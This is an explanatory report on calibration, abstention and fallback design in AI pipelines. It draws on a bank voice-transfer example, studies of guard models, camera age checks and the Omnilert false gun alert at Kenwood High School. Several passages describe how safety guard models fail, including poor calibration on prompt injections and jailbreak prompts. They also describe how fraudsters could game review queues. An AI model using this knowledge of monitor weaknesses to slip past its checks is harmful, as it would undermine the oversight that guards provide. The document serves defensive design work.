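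A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations and estimates whether its output is right. It may pick up information that the model's stated confidence lacks. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that calibration and stated confidence lie along unrelated directions in the activations. However, a company that rents its recognizer from a provider usually can't see the activations a probe needs. If the provider updates the model, the old probe may stop working.

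Input quality measures don't depend on the upstream model, so its overconfidence doesn't affect them, but they are crude. In the medical scribe experiment, background voices did far more damage than background hum, and a measure of volume alone can't distinguish the two. Line quality also doesn't show whether the caller used a word outside the recognizer's vocabulary.

A separate error predictor learns from examples of right and wrong outputs. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, fine-tuned Whisper to score each word of a transcript using both the transcript and the audio. Their smallest version matched a standard error predictor of similar size on familiar data and beat it on eight unfamiliar datasets. The audio matters because a predictor given only the transcript can detect garbled wording but not a plausible mistake, such as "transfer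 100" when the caller said 1000.

### Measuring calibration and ranking

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts cases into bands by score, finds the gap in each band between the mean score and the share of outputs that were right, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in band b, acc_b is the share that were right and conf_b is the mean score. Suppose the recognizer scores 1,000 of the bank's calls as follows.

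| Mean score | Calls | Adequate transcripts | Share adequate | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 800 | 776 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 0.90 | 150 | 120 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| 0.70 | 50 | 28 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| All | 1,000 | 924 | 0.924 | | ECE = 0.030 |

The ECE of 0.03 is low mainly because four fifths of the calls are easy. The gaps are at least ten times larger among the 200 doubtful calls, where the bank most needs the signal.

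For ranking quality, a common measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), where "coverage" means the decided share. Sort N cases from the highest score to the lowest, and let R(k) be the error rate among the top k. Then

AURC = (1/N) · Σ R(k), summed over k from 1 to N.

Suppose one of five transcripts is corrupted. If it has the lowest score, the successive error rates are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.2, so the AURC is 0.04. If it has the highest score, the rates are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2, so the AURC is 0.46. A random order gives an AURC of 0.2 on average, which is the overall error rate.

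Even a perfect ranking has an area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) above zero if the model makes any errors, because deciding every case includes those errors. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the best possible accuracy for each share c of cases decided. If overall accuracy is a, a perfect ranking makes no errors until c reaches a, and beyond that its accuracy is a/c. A model with few errors can therefore have a lower AURC than a model that ranks its errors better. Subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking from each model's AURC gives a fairer comparison of how well they rank.

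### When a good ranking comes with bad probabilities

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested how well scores from guards and other yes-or-no models support automatic decisions. On a dataset containing prompt injections, which are texts that try to slip instructions into a model's input, the small open guard Qwen3Guard almost always scored an attack higher than a harmless input (AUC 0.968). But its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.474.

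When the guard allowed every input that scored below 0.15, attacks made up 47.8% of the allowed inputs. Calibrated scores would have kept that share to at most 15%. Half of the test inputs were attacks, and the rule let through about 92% of them because nearly all the scores were below 0.15. The scores still ranked attacks above harmless inputs reasonably well, so with a threshold chosen using labeled cases, the guard accepted 93.1% of harmless inputs, and attacks made up 13.5% of what it allowed.

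A model can also be well calibrated but poor at telling cases apart. When judging whether documents were relevant to a question, a small model called Kev had an ECE of 0.051 but an AUC of 0.599, not much better than chance. Fine-tuning raised its AUC to 0.81 but worsened its calibration, raising its ECE to 0.16.

The bank needs only a good ranking to send the lowest-scoring calls to staff, but it also needs calibrated probabilities to weigh the cost of a review against the expected loss. For the middle band in the table above, the bank would expect 10% of transcripts to be corrupted when the true figure is 20%, and so would underestimate its losses by half.

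### Temperature scaling

The most common repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling. A classifier first computes a raw score z_j, called a logit, for each possible answer j, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T first:

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ exp(z_k / T).

A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. If a guard's logit for "safe" is 4 higher than its logit for "unsafe", its probability for "safe" is 0.98 when T is 1, 0.88 when T is 2 and 0.69 when T is 5. On a set of labeled cases, developers pick the T that minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

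Temperature scaling doesn't change which answer is most probable, so the verdicts stay the same if the guard picks that answer. The ranking of cases by confidence also stays the same when there are two possible answers, but it can shift a little when there are three or more. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on images with 100 classes and found that temperature scaling improved expected calibration error (ECE) but left the ranking gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because averaging can reorder the cases.

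### How well calibrated guards are

Guards also compute confidence in their own verdicts, but as if the upstream output were correct. Suppose the bank's guard is 95% confident that "transfer 100" is harmless, and that this figure is accurate for adequate transcripts. If only 60% of transcripts from noisy streets are adequate, and the guard is right half the time on the others, the probability that its verdict is right is about 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%. The guard's confidence therefore can't replace a signal about the transcript's reliability.

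A guard model's confidence is often unreliable even when the guard reads the original text. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024, presented at ICLR 2025) tested nine guards on twelve datasets. The study measured confidence by converting the logits for each guard's two verdict words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", into probabilities. Average expected calibration error (ECE) for user prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. For model responses, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Several guards, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

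Attacks made calibration much worse. On prompts that people had rewritten to get around safety measures, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 34.9% to 69.3%. WildGuard, the best classifier of these prompts, had the lowest ECE. The guards were better calibrated on the responses to the same prompts, with ECE between 12.1% and 30.8%.

Llama Guard's calibration depended on which model wrote the response. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. Each group had only 33 to 69 responses, and small samples tend to inflate ECE, so these figures are rough. Still, a team that replaces its upstream model should probably check the guard's calibration again.

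Recalibration fixed only part of this. Liu and colleagues first fitted temperatures on XSTest and applied them to the other datasets, which lowered Llama Guard's ECE on WildGuardMix prompts only from 28.6% to 26.0%. A temperature fitted on just 100 labeled examples from WildGuardMix itself lowered it to 19.9%. For Llama Guard 3 on responses, the XSTest temperature raised ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while one fitted on matching data lowered it to 8.6%. A hundred labeled examples from the target dataset seem to improve calibration more than several hundred from a different one.

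The researchers also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labeled cases. They gave each guard a blank input, treated any leaning towards "safe" or "unsafe" as bias, and corrected for it. WildGuard gave a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe. The method slightly improved average ECE on prompts for five of six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On responses, it nearly tripled the ECE of MD-Judge, which had been the best-calibrated guard. Unlike temperature scaling, contextual calibration can also change a guard's verdicts.

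*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) extended this work to general-purpose language models acting as moderators, comparing three confidence signals for six open models. Its benchmark has about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, split roughly evenly between harmful and harmless. Lower is better for every figure in the table.

| Model | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence | AURC, token probability | AURC, stated confidence | AURC, agreement of five samples |
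|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability for all six models, but it was worse at ranking their errors. Agreement did poorly, probably in part because five yes-or-no samples can split in only three ways (5–0, 4–1 or 3–2), so many cases tie.

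All six models were overconfident. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, without changing any verdict. How much abstention helped depended on how each model's confidence ranked the items. When each model judged only the half of the items it was most confident about, Gemma's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, while OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%.

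OLMo had a low ECE but missed 54% of harmful items. Llama flagged 85% of harmless items, and its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on harmless ones, so teams should calculate ECE separately for the two groups. Hu also tested four dedicated guards on the same items. They were better calibrated than the general models on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

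More recent models still have the problem. Messoudi and Mansar found that GPT-6-Luna, which OpenAI offers through an interface for yes-or-no decisions, had an ECE of 0.103 on one moderation dataset and 0.297 on another. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested several models built for such decisions and found that the dataset accounted for 58% of the variance in their overconfidence, and the model for only 15%. A calibration figure from a vendor's benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well calibrated the same model will be on the bank's calls.

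### Predicting a guard's mistakes from outside

Many guards return only a verdict, and privacy rules may prevent staff from reading the cases to check it. To address both problems, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained a separate evaluator and tested it at Microsoft in *CorrectGuard*. The evaluator receives a text x and the guard's verdict ŷ, and estimates P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ), the probability that the verdict matches the true label y. It needs no access to the guard's internals.

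The evaluator will be used on unfamiliar text, so the researchers tested it on unfamiliar text. They trained it on 12 of 13 public datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until each dataset had been the test set once. The datasets covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract information, and ordinary harmless text.

They compared three kinds of evaluator: GPT-5.4 with instructions and ten labeled examples, fine-tuned smaller language models, and a small neural network using an embedding (a list of numbers representing the text's meaning). The baseline is to trust every verdict, so its accuracy equals the guard's. The table shows how many percentage points the evaluators gained over that baseline, using the best GPT-5.4 instructions and the best fine-tuned model for each guard.

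| Guard | Accuracy | Miss rate | GPT-5.4 | Fine-tuned model | Embedding network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.58 | 59% | +25.8 | +14.8 | +14.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.68 | 46% | +11.2 | +8.2 | +3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 0.69 | 49% | +13.6 | +6.8 | +1.2 |

The gain of nearly 26 points may simply reflect that GPT-5.4 is a better classifier than a guard with 2 billion parameters. When there are only two possible verdicts, knowing that one is wrong means knowing the right one, so predicting the guard's mistakes is the same task as classifying the text again. If GPT-5.4 is the better classifier, a team that can afford it could use it as the guard. The results from the smaller evaluators are better evidence that the method is practical, because those models are cheap enough to run on all traffic.

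GPT-5.4's interface gave no probabilities for its answers, so Faulkner and colleagues measured ranking only for the other evaluators. Without an evaluator, the AURC for the three guards ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. The best evaluator for each guard lowered it to between 0.17 and 0.22. If up to 15% of the kept verdicts could be wrong, the system could keep 37.5% to 52.0% of all verdicts, depending on the guard. With a 10% limit, it could keep 23.8% to 36.1%.

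The researchers read these observed error rates off curves drawn with the test cases' true labels. A working system wouldn't have those labels, so a threshold chosen in advance could do worse. The curves also pool all 13 datasets, so some of an evaluator's measured performance could come from telling easy datasets from hard ones, but not all of it. Within single datasets, guards were right about 29 percentage points more often on the fifth of cases that the evaluator fine-tuned from Phi-4 scored highest than on the fifth it scored lowest.

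The probabilities were poorly calibrated. The best expected calibration error (ECE) for any pairing of evaluator and guard was 0.206, and Faulkner and colleagues advise against using the scores to estimate a guard's accuracy on live traffic. Results varied a lot between datasets. With Granite Guardian, the most successful GPT-5.4 evaluators improved results on 11 of the 13 datasets, but not on llmail, a set of prompt injections sent by email, or openorca, a set of harmless text. With Qwen3Guard, the GPT-5.4 evaluators improved results on only six to eight datasets.

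Another evaluator receives only a scrambled numerical representation of the text, for settings where even a machine isn't allowed to read the text itself. At a 10% error rate, it could keep less than 2% of the verdicts from two of the guards.

In a pipeline, an evaluator's input matters as much as its training. CorrectGuard's evaluators read the same text as the guard. If that text were a transcript, they could detect when the guard misjudged an adequate transcript, but they would usually miss an amount that had been transcribed incorrectly. Detecting that error requires an evaluator with access to the audio, like the one Aggarwal and colleagues built.

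### What to pass to the guard

A confidence signal helps only if it reaches the guard. Suppose on the bad line, the recognizer gives "transfer 100" a probability of 0.55, "transfer 1000" 0.40 and "transfer 10" 0.05. If it passes on only its top answer (a hard label), the guard receives "transfer 100" and allows the request.

If the recognizer adds the score of 0.55, the guard can abstain. But it can't tell whether the doubt is about the amount or about a harmless word, so it will also send many calls to staff for no good reason. A ranked list of the three readings shows that the amount is in doubt and that one reading breaks the 500-dollar limit. With the probabilities attached, the guard can add up the readings z that break the limit:

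P(over the limit) = Σ p(z) · 1[z > 500] = 0.40.

A set of possible amounts such as {100, 1000} has no probabilities, but a filter can still use it by allowing the transfer only if every amount in the set is within the limit.

A designer can derive the hard label, the score or the set from the list with probabilities, but can't recover the list from any of them. Rounding also loses information. Rabanser and Papernot warn against repairing calibration by replacing all the scores in a band with one value, because this erases the ranking of cases within the band. Suppose the bank's recognizer labeled the 1,000 calls in the earlier table only as high, medium or low confidence, and staff could review 100. They would review the 50 low-confidence calls and have to pick the other 50 at random from the 150 medium-confidence ones.

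The alternatives in a longer list may differ only in an "um" or a street name, and the right amount may not be among them. If the recognizer is overconfident and gives "transfer 1000" a probability of 0.01, the sum will be just as misleading as the hard label. Checking an amount against a limit takes almost no time, but a guard that is a language model has to read every alternative, so checking ten takes about ten times as much computation as checking one. The bank could avoid most of that extra computation by asking for alternatives only for the words its rule depends on.

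## Deciding when to abstain and what happens next

Once a guard has a probability that a case is harmful, it can allow the case, block it or send it to a person. The best choice depends on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose the bank rates a missed fraudulent transfer at 100, a wrongly blocked transfer at 5 and a staff review at 1. Only the ratios between these numbers affect the choice.

### A rule with three actions

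Let p be the probability that a call is harmful. Allowing it has an expected loss of 100p, and blocking it has an expected loss of 5(1 − p). A review has a loss of 1 whatever p is, as long as the staff always reach the right answer.

| Probability of harm | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 4.98 | 1 | Allow |
| 1.25% | 1.25 | 4.94 | 1 | Review |
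| 5% | 5.00 | 4.75 | 1 | Review |
| 50% | 50.00 | 2.50 | 1 | Review |
| 90% | 90.00 | 0.50 | 1 | Block |

Allowing is cheaper than a review when 100p < 1, so the guard should allow calls below 1%. Blocking is cheaper than a review when 5(1 − p) < 1, so it should block calls above 80%. It should send everything in between to staff. With a miss costing C_m, a false alarm C_f and a review C_r, the guard should abstain when

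C_r / C_m < p < 1 − C_r / C_f.

Chow's rule for two possible answers is the version in which both kinds of mistake cost the same.

Without reviewers, the bank's guard would switch from allowing to blocking at a probability of 5/105, or about 4.8%, where either action has an expected cost of 4.76. No review can save more than that, so a bank whose reviews cost more than 4.76 should never use them.

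Reviewers' mistakes change the upper limit much more than the lower one. If staff approve one in ten harmful transfers, a review costs 1 + 10p, where p is the probability that the transfer is harmful. The guard should then allow calls when p is below 1.1% and block them when p is above 27%.

### Adding the reliability of the transcript

The guard's own estimate of harm takes the transcript at face value, so it isn't yet the p that the rule needs. Let q₁ be the guard's estimate given an adequate transcript, q₀ the share of harmful calls among those with corrupted transcripts, and r the reliability of this transcript. The law of total probability gives

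p = r · q₁ + (1 − r) · q₀.

Suppose the guard estimates a 0.5% chance of harm, and 3% of calls with corrupted transcripts are harmful. On a clear line with r = 0.98, p is 0.49% + 0.06% = 0.55%, and the guard should allow the call. On a bad line with r = 0.70, p is 0.35% + 0.90% = 1.25%, and it should send the call to staff, even if the transcript is identical. The decision changes at r = 0.80, where p is exactly 1%.

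The 3% is close to what the bank's earlier figures imply. If one call in a hundred is harmful, and 18.8% of harmful calls and 7.6% of all calls have corrupted transcripts, then the share of calls with corrupted transcripts that are harmful is 1% × 18.8% / 7.6% = 2.5%.

The formula assumes that the reliability r is calibrated and that it reflects the transcript itself as well as the line, since a transcript can be garbled even when the speaker is in a quiet room. It also assumes that the guard's estimate applies only to adequate transcripts. A guard trained on machine transcripts may already allow for their usual errors, in which case the formula would count those errors twice.

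The weakest assumption is probably that all corrupted transcripts carry the same risk, since one that still contains a threat is more worrying than one that looks innocent. In the earlier example, the guard caught half of the harmful calls with corrupted transcripts, so the harm rate among corrupted transcripts that look harmless would be nearer 1.5% than 3%. With q₀ at 1.5%, the call on the bad line has a p of 0.80%, and the guard should allow it after all. The bank therefore has to measure q₀ by having staff listen to some of the calls that the guard was about to allow. If q₀ turns out to be below 1%, a bad transcript alone is never enough to justify a review.

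It is tempting to multiply the two confidence scores instead. The guard is 99.5% confident that the call is harmless, and the transcript is 70% reliable, so the product is about 70%, which seems to leave a 30% chance of harm. For the clear line the same method gives 2.5%, and both calls go to staff. The algebra explains why these figures are so high:

1 − r · (1 − q₁) = r · q₁ + (1 − r) · 1.

This is the formula above with q₀ set to 100%, so it treats every call with a corrupted transcript as harmful. Multiplying the harm estimate by r is worse, because it treats all those calls as harmless. It gives 0.35% for the bad line and 0.49% for the clear one, as if a bad line made a call safer. The product r · (1 − q₁) is the probability that the transcript is adequate and the call is harmless, not the overall probability that the call is harmless.

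### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | What the bank would do | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default block | Refuse the transfer | Harmless callers | Shuts out people whom the recognizer handles badly |
| Better input | Ask the caller to repeat or type the amount | Callers, in seconds | The same noise can spoil the second attempt |
| Second check | Run another recognizer, or a guard that takes in sound | The bank, in computing time | Both models may make the same mistake |
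| Human review | Have a staff member listen | The bank, and callers who wait | Slow, with limited capacity |
| More restricted model | Switch to an assistant that can't move money | Harmless callers, in lost features | Some harm may still be possible |

When a guard abstains, the fallback needs information that the guard didn't have. If the guard read only the transcript of a call, a reviewer has to listen to the call itself, and a second classifier needs more than the same transcript.

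Getting a better input often has the lowest cost because it addresses the doubt directly. If asking the caller to type the amount costs 0.2 and settles nine cases in ten, and staff take the rest at a cost of 1 each, the average cost is 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3, compared with 1 if staff take every case. This works for a misheard amount, but it wouldn't help if someone in the room is threatening the caller.

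Sending a call to a more restricted model is a fourth action in the cost rule. Suppose this costs a harmless caller 0.6 and prevents 95% of the harm from a harmful one. Its expected cost is 5p + 0.6(1 − p). The guard should then allow calls with p below about 0.6%, send those up to 9% to the restricted model and those up to 80% to staff, and block the rest. The call on the bad line, with p at 1.25%, would go to the restricted model without staff review.

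### When there are too many cases to review

Suppose 600 calls a day fall between 1% and 80%, but staff can review only 200. Taking the least reliable transcripts first would be a mistake, and so would taking the calls most likely to be harmful. What matters is how much a review saves compared with the best automatic action:

saving = min(100p, 5(1 − p)) − 1.

A review saves 0.25 on a call with a 1.25% chance of harm, 3.75 at 5%, and only 0.5 at 70%, where blocking was already a good choice. The bank can prioritize calls the same way by raising the price it assigns to a review until staff can handle the queue. At a price of 3, staff would see only calls with a 3% to 40% chance of harm, while the guard would allow calls below that range and block those above it.

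Fraudsters can exploit this by flooding the bank with garbled calls. If that raises the price to 3, a fraudulent call at 2.5% that staff would normally have reviewed goes through. Limiting reviews per caller helps, as does asking for a better input first, because that takes up the caller's time before the staff's. Fraudsters can also benefit from mumbling on purpose if tired reviewers are easier to fool than the guard. The bank can check whether they are by placing test calls and comparing how many the guard and the reviewers stop. Deliberate mumbling also raises q₀, since more of the bad transcripts then come from fraudsters.

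Honest callers with accents that the recognizer handles badly are reviewed more often. If 5% of most people's calls fall below the reliability limit but 30% of theirs do, they face six times as many reviews without being any more likely to commit fraud. Using one q₀ for everybody makes this worse, because the 3% comes partly from fraudsters who chose noisy lines. Suppose only 0.8% of the transcripts corrupted because of accents belong to harmful calls. With that q₀ and a guard estimate of 0.5%, p can't exceed 0.8% for these callers, so the rule stops sending them to review on reliability grounds. The bank should therefore estimate q₀ separately for different causes of corruption where it has enough checked calls. It would still need a better recognizer, since bad transcripts also hide real fraud against these customers.

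### Age checks with a safety margin

Age checks by camera use a simple form of abstention. Under a policy called Challenge 25, software estimates a person's age from a photo and lets them through if the estimate is 25 or more. Everyone else has to prove their age another way, such as with an identity document, even where the legal age is 18.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested this policy at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The August 2025 edition covers 33 algorithms. Even the most accurate one was off by 2.2 years on average when estimating the ages of 18- to 24-year-olds from good photos, so a threshold at 18 would let many 17-year-olds through. The seven-year margin is larger than most of these errors.

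The table shows how five of the algorithms did on good photos, with thresholds of 25 and 28.

| Algorithm | 17-year-olds let through, at 25 | At 28 | Adults sent to another check, at 25 | At 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Regula 000 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Yoti 003 | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| ROC 001 | 6.8% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 15.1% |
| Viante 000 | 37.3% | 9.5% | 3.6% | 10.5% |

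The median algorithm let through 7.8% of 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25, and the worst let through 52.2%.

The figures for adults give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71. Seven of those 54 ages are below 25, so even a perfect estimator would send 13.0% of adults to another check. Regula's 12.6% is almost the same, so the extra checks come mainly from the margin and fall on young adults. Regula's algorithm would send about 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds to another check. A nightclub with mostly young customers would therefore have to check a far larger share of them than the table suggests.

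Whether a higher threshold is worthwhile depends on the ages of the customers. Suppose 50 adults try to buy alcohol at a shop for every 17-year-old who does, and the adults are spread evenly over the ages in NIST's figures. For every thousand 17-year-olds, moving Regula's threshold from 25 to 28 would stop 19 more of them and send another 3,200 adults to a check. That is about 168 extra checks for each sale prevented, which would be too many at the bank's ratio of 100 reviews to one miss.

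Averages also hide large differences between groups. Regula's algorithm let through about 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, but 0.3% of boys born there. The figures for Eastern Europe were 2% and zero. The samples are small enough that the 7% could be off by a couple of points. Most algorithms let through more girls than boys, but an early one from Neurotechnology let through 76% of the East African boys and 39% of the girls. Hanaoka (2025) reported in *FATE* that average errors for people aged 14 to 30 were smallest for Eastern European men, at 1.8 years, and largest for East African women, at 3.3 years.

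A single threshold gives these groups different protection. More children get through in groups whose ages the software overestimates, and more adults have to show documents in groups whose ages it underestimates. Separate thresholds could even this out, but the shop would have to know each customer's sex and place of birth, which is more intrusive than asking for proof of age.

Photo quality can also affect accuracy. The good photos come from immigration offices and have plain backgrounds and no glasses. NIST (2026) also describes webcam photos from border crossings, in which heads are often turned and faces poorly lit. Jumio's average error for 18- to 24-year-olds rose from 3.4 years on the office photos to 5.6 on the border photos, and its algorithm gave no estimate for 4.3% of the border photos. Idemia's first algorithm was about equally accurate on both sets, with an average error of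 2.6 years on the office photos and 2.5 on the border photos.

Challenge 25 applies the same threshold to a sharp photo and a dim one. A system that measured photo quality could raise the threshold for bad photos or ask for another picture. But if retakes are unlimited, a 17-year-old may eventually get an estimate above the threshold. Hanaoka and colleagues also ran the algorithms on self-portraits that an artist took every day in almost the same pose, and the estimates changed from one day to the next by one to three years on average, depending on the algorithm. NIST's test doesn't measure the effect of repeated attempts, nor does it cover disguises, makeup or the second check.

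The best algorithms have improved since NIST began these tests. The lowest false positive rate for Challenge 25 was 1.7% in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. In May 2024, Biometric Update reported rates of 4.7% on office photos and 13.0% on border photos. The 2024 office figure matches NIST's rate for 17-year-olds, so the 2026 figure is probably the same measure. Most of the improvement came by August 2025, when the best rate was 1.9%, and the small drop since then is within the margin of error.

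### What ChatGPT does when it can't tell

ChatGPT estimates a user's age without a photo. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time, and the age the user gave. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to its under-18 protections, which reduce content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. An adult can have these protections removed by taking a selfie through Persona, an identity-checking company.

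This approach combines a more restricted model with a better input, which only adults who want the full version have to supply. It is also hard to abuse by making the age model uncertain, because a teenager who does so gets the teenage version. A teenager can gain only by looking like an adult.

Adults whom the model misclassifies as minors have to verify their age to use the adult version. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that a prediction can change, so an account can lose the adult version later. The user then gets an email and a prompt to verify, but can keep using the restricted version without doing so. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a selfie, a government document or both. OpenAI generally stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it.

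In January 2026 OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always" have a quick way to confirm their age. According to its current help page, the option varies by account, although adults restricted by an updated prediction can verify at any time. OpenAI gives no error rate on either page, so it is unclear how many adults have to verify their age.

### The canceled alert at Kenwood High School

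A correct review can still fail to prevent harm if people act on the original alert. This happened on October 20, 2025, at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The county's schools use Omnilert, a system that searches camera footage for guns. It flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who had been eating Doritos outside with friends after football practice.

The school system gave The Baltimore Banner this timeline, and the times in Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, agree with it.

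| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | School safety staff and a state school safety facilitator review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive |

Police drew their guns, handcuffed Allen and searched him, but found no weapon. The review had taken about two minutes, and the principal reported the alert 11 minutes after the cancellation.

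The district sends alerts to principals for awareness at the same time as its safety staff review them. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation text, The Baltimore Banner reported. The principal told investigators that they noticed the text only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

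The district's explanation changed slightly. Its spokesperson first said the principal didn't know about the cancellation and had followed protocol by alerting the school's officer. She later clarified that administrators should work directly with the central security office, as The Baltimore Banner reported in the week of the incident. The district also said the technology had worked as intended.

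Omnilert's staff had looked at the image too. The company's spokesperson said they verified it and passed it on because it closely resembled someone holding a gun. The spokesperson blamed the lighting, the color of the bag and the way Allen held it. In a statement to CNN, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025), the company expressed regret but said that "the process functioned as intended". Allen saw the image and said it looked like a bag of chips. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of his hand, and found no sign of racial bias. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part.

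Both organizations can fairly say that the district's reviewers quickly reached the right answer, but the original alert stayed on the principal's phone and still looked urgent. A safer design would hold back the alert until the reviewers had decided, or at least replace the image with the cancellation on every phone. Holding it back would delay the warning by a minute or two when the gun is real, which may be why the district informs principals at once.

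Nearby Charles County uses Omnilert but sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that the district had had no false positives. Charles County has far fewer students, so this is only weak evidence that its approach is better.

According to the inspector general, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years required police notification. That is fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags. Matthews points out that the other alerts were not all software errors, since some involved replica weapons or objects worth a closer look. But calling the police on an unreviewed alert would nearly always be unnecessary. A lawsuit over the incident alleges that the software gave a 90% probability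 that Allen had a gun. If so, that number was probably a poor guide to whether police were needed.

The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of by text, and hold training twice a year. Fifteen people had received the Kenwood alert, ten of them from the police department. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. Investigators couldn't confirm that staff had attended the original training, because the district supplied no attendance records.

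Four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026, alleging that the officers held all four at gunpoint and handcuffed them. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their claim that officials introduced the system "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The students want damages and a ban on the system until the district and police adopt adequate verification and training. No court has ruled on the allegations.

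Omnilert also faces a lawsuit from a student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. The student claims that the system was running but failed to detect the gunman's handgun before he fired. That claim is unproven too. If it is true, better handling of alerts would have made no difference, because the reviewers see only what the software flags.

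## What conformal methods guarantee for one decision

The bank's rule for allowing, blocking or reviewing a call needs calibrated probabilities, which recognizers and guards often don't provide. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, can use even badly calibrated scores to produce sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate. That guarantee holds on average over many calls and does not apply to the call in progress on its own.

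### Building a prediction set

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which keeps its calibration cases apart from the model's training data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) set out the steps in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The bank could follow them like this, with a permitted error of 10%:

1. Choose a score that is high when the model is badly wrong. The bank uses 1 minus the probability that the recognizer gave to the amount the caller really said.
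2. Collect calibration cases. Staff listen to 99 calls that the recognizer never trained on and write down the true amounts, which gives the bank 99 scores.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new call, put every amount that would score 0.85 or less into the prediction set. These are the amounts to which the recognizer gives a probability of at least 0.15.

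On the bad line, only "transfer 100" (0.55) and "transfer 1000" (0.40) reach 0.15, so the prediction set is {100, 1000}.

With n calibration cases and a permitted error of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and 10% error, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If k is larger than n, no such score exists, and the set has to include every possible amount. A 10% error rate therefore takes at least 9 calibration cases, and a 1% error rate takes at least 99.

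The same thing happens if the recognizer's list of alternatives often lacks the true amount. An amount missing from the list has probability zero and so a score of 1. If the true amount is missing in ten or more of the 99 calibration calls, the threshold is 1 and every set contains every amount.

### Why the guarantee holds

The method assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 99 calibration calls and the new call would not change their joint distribution. Independent calls from the same source satisfy this assumption. The assumption fails if the bank calibrates only on calls its guard blocked, or if fraudsters change their behavior after calibration.

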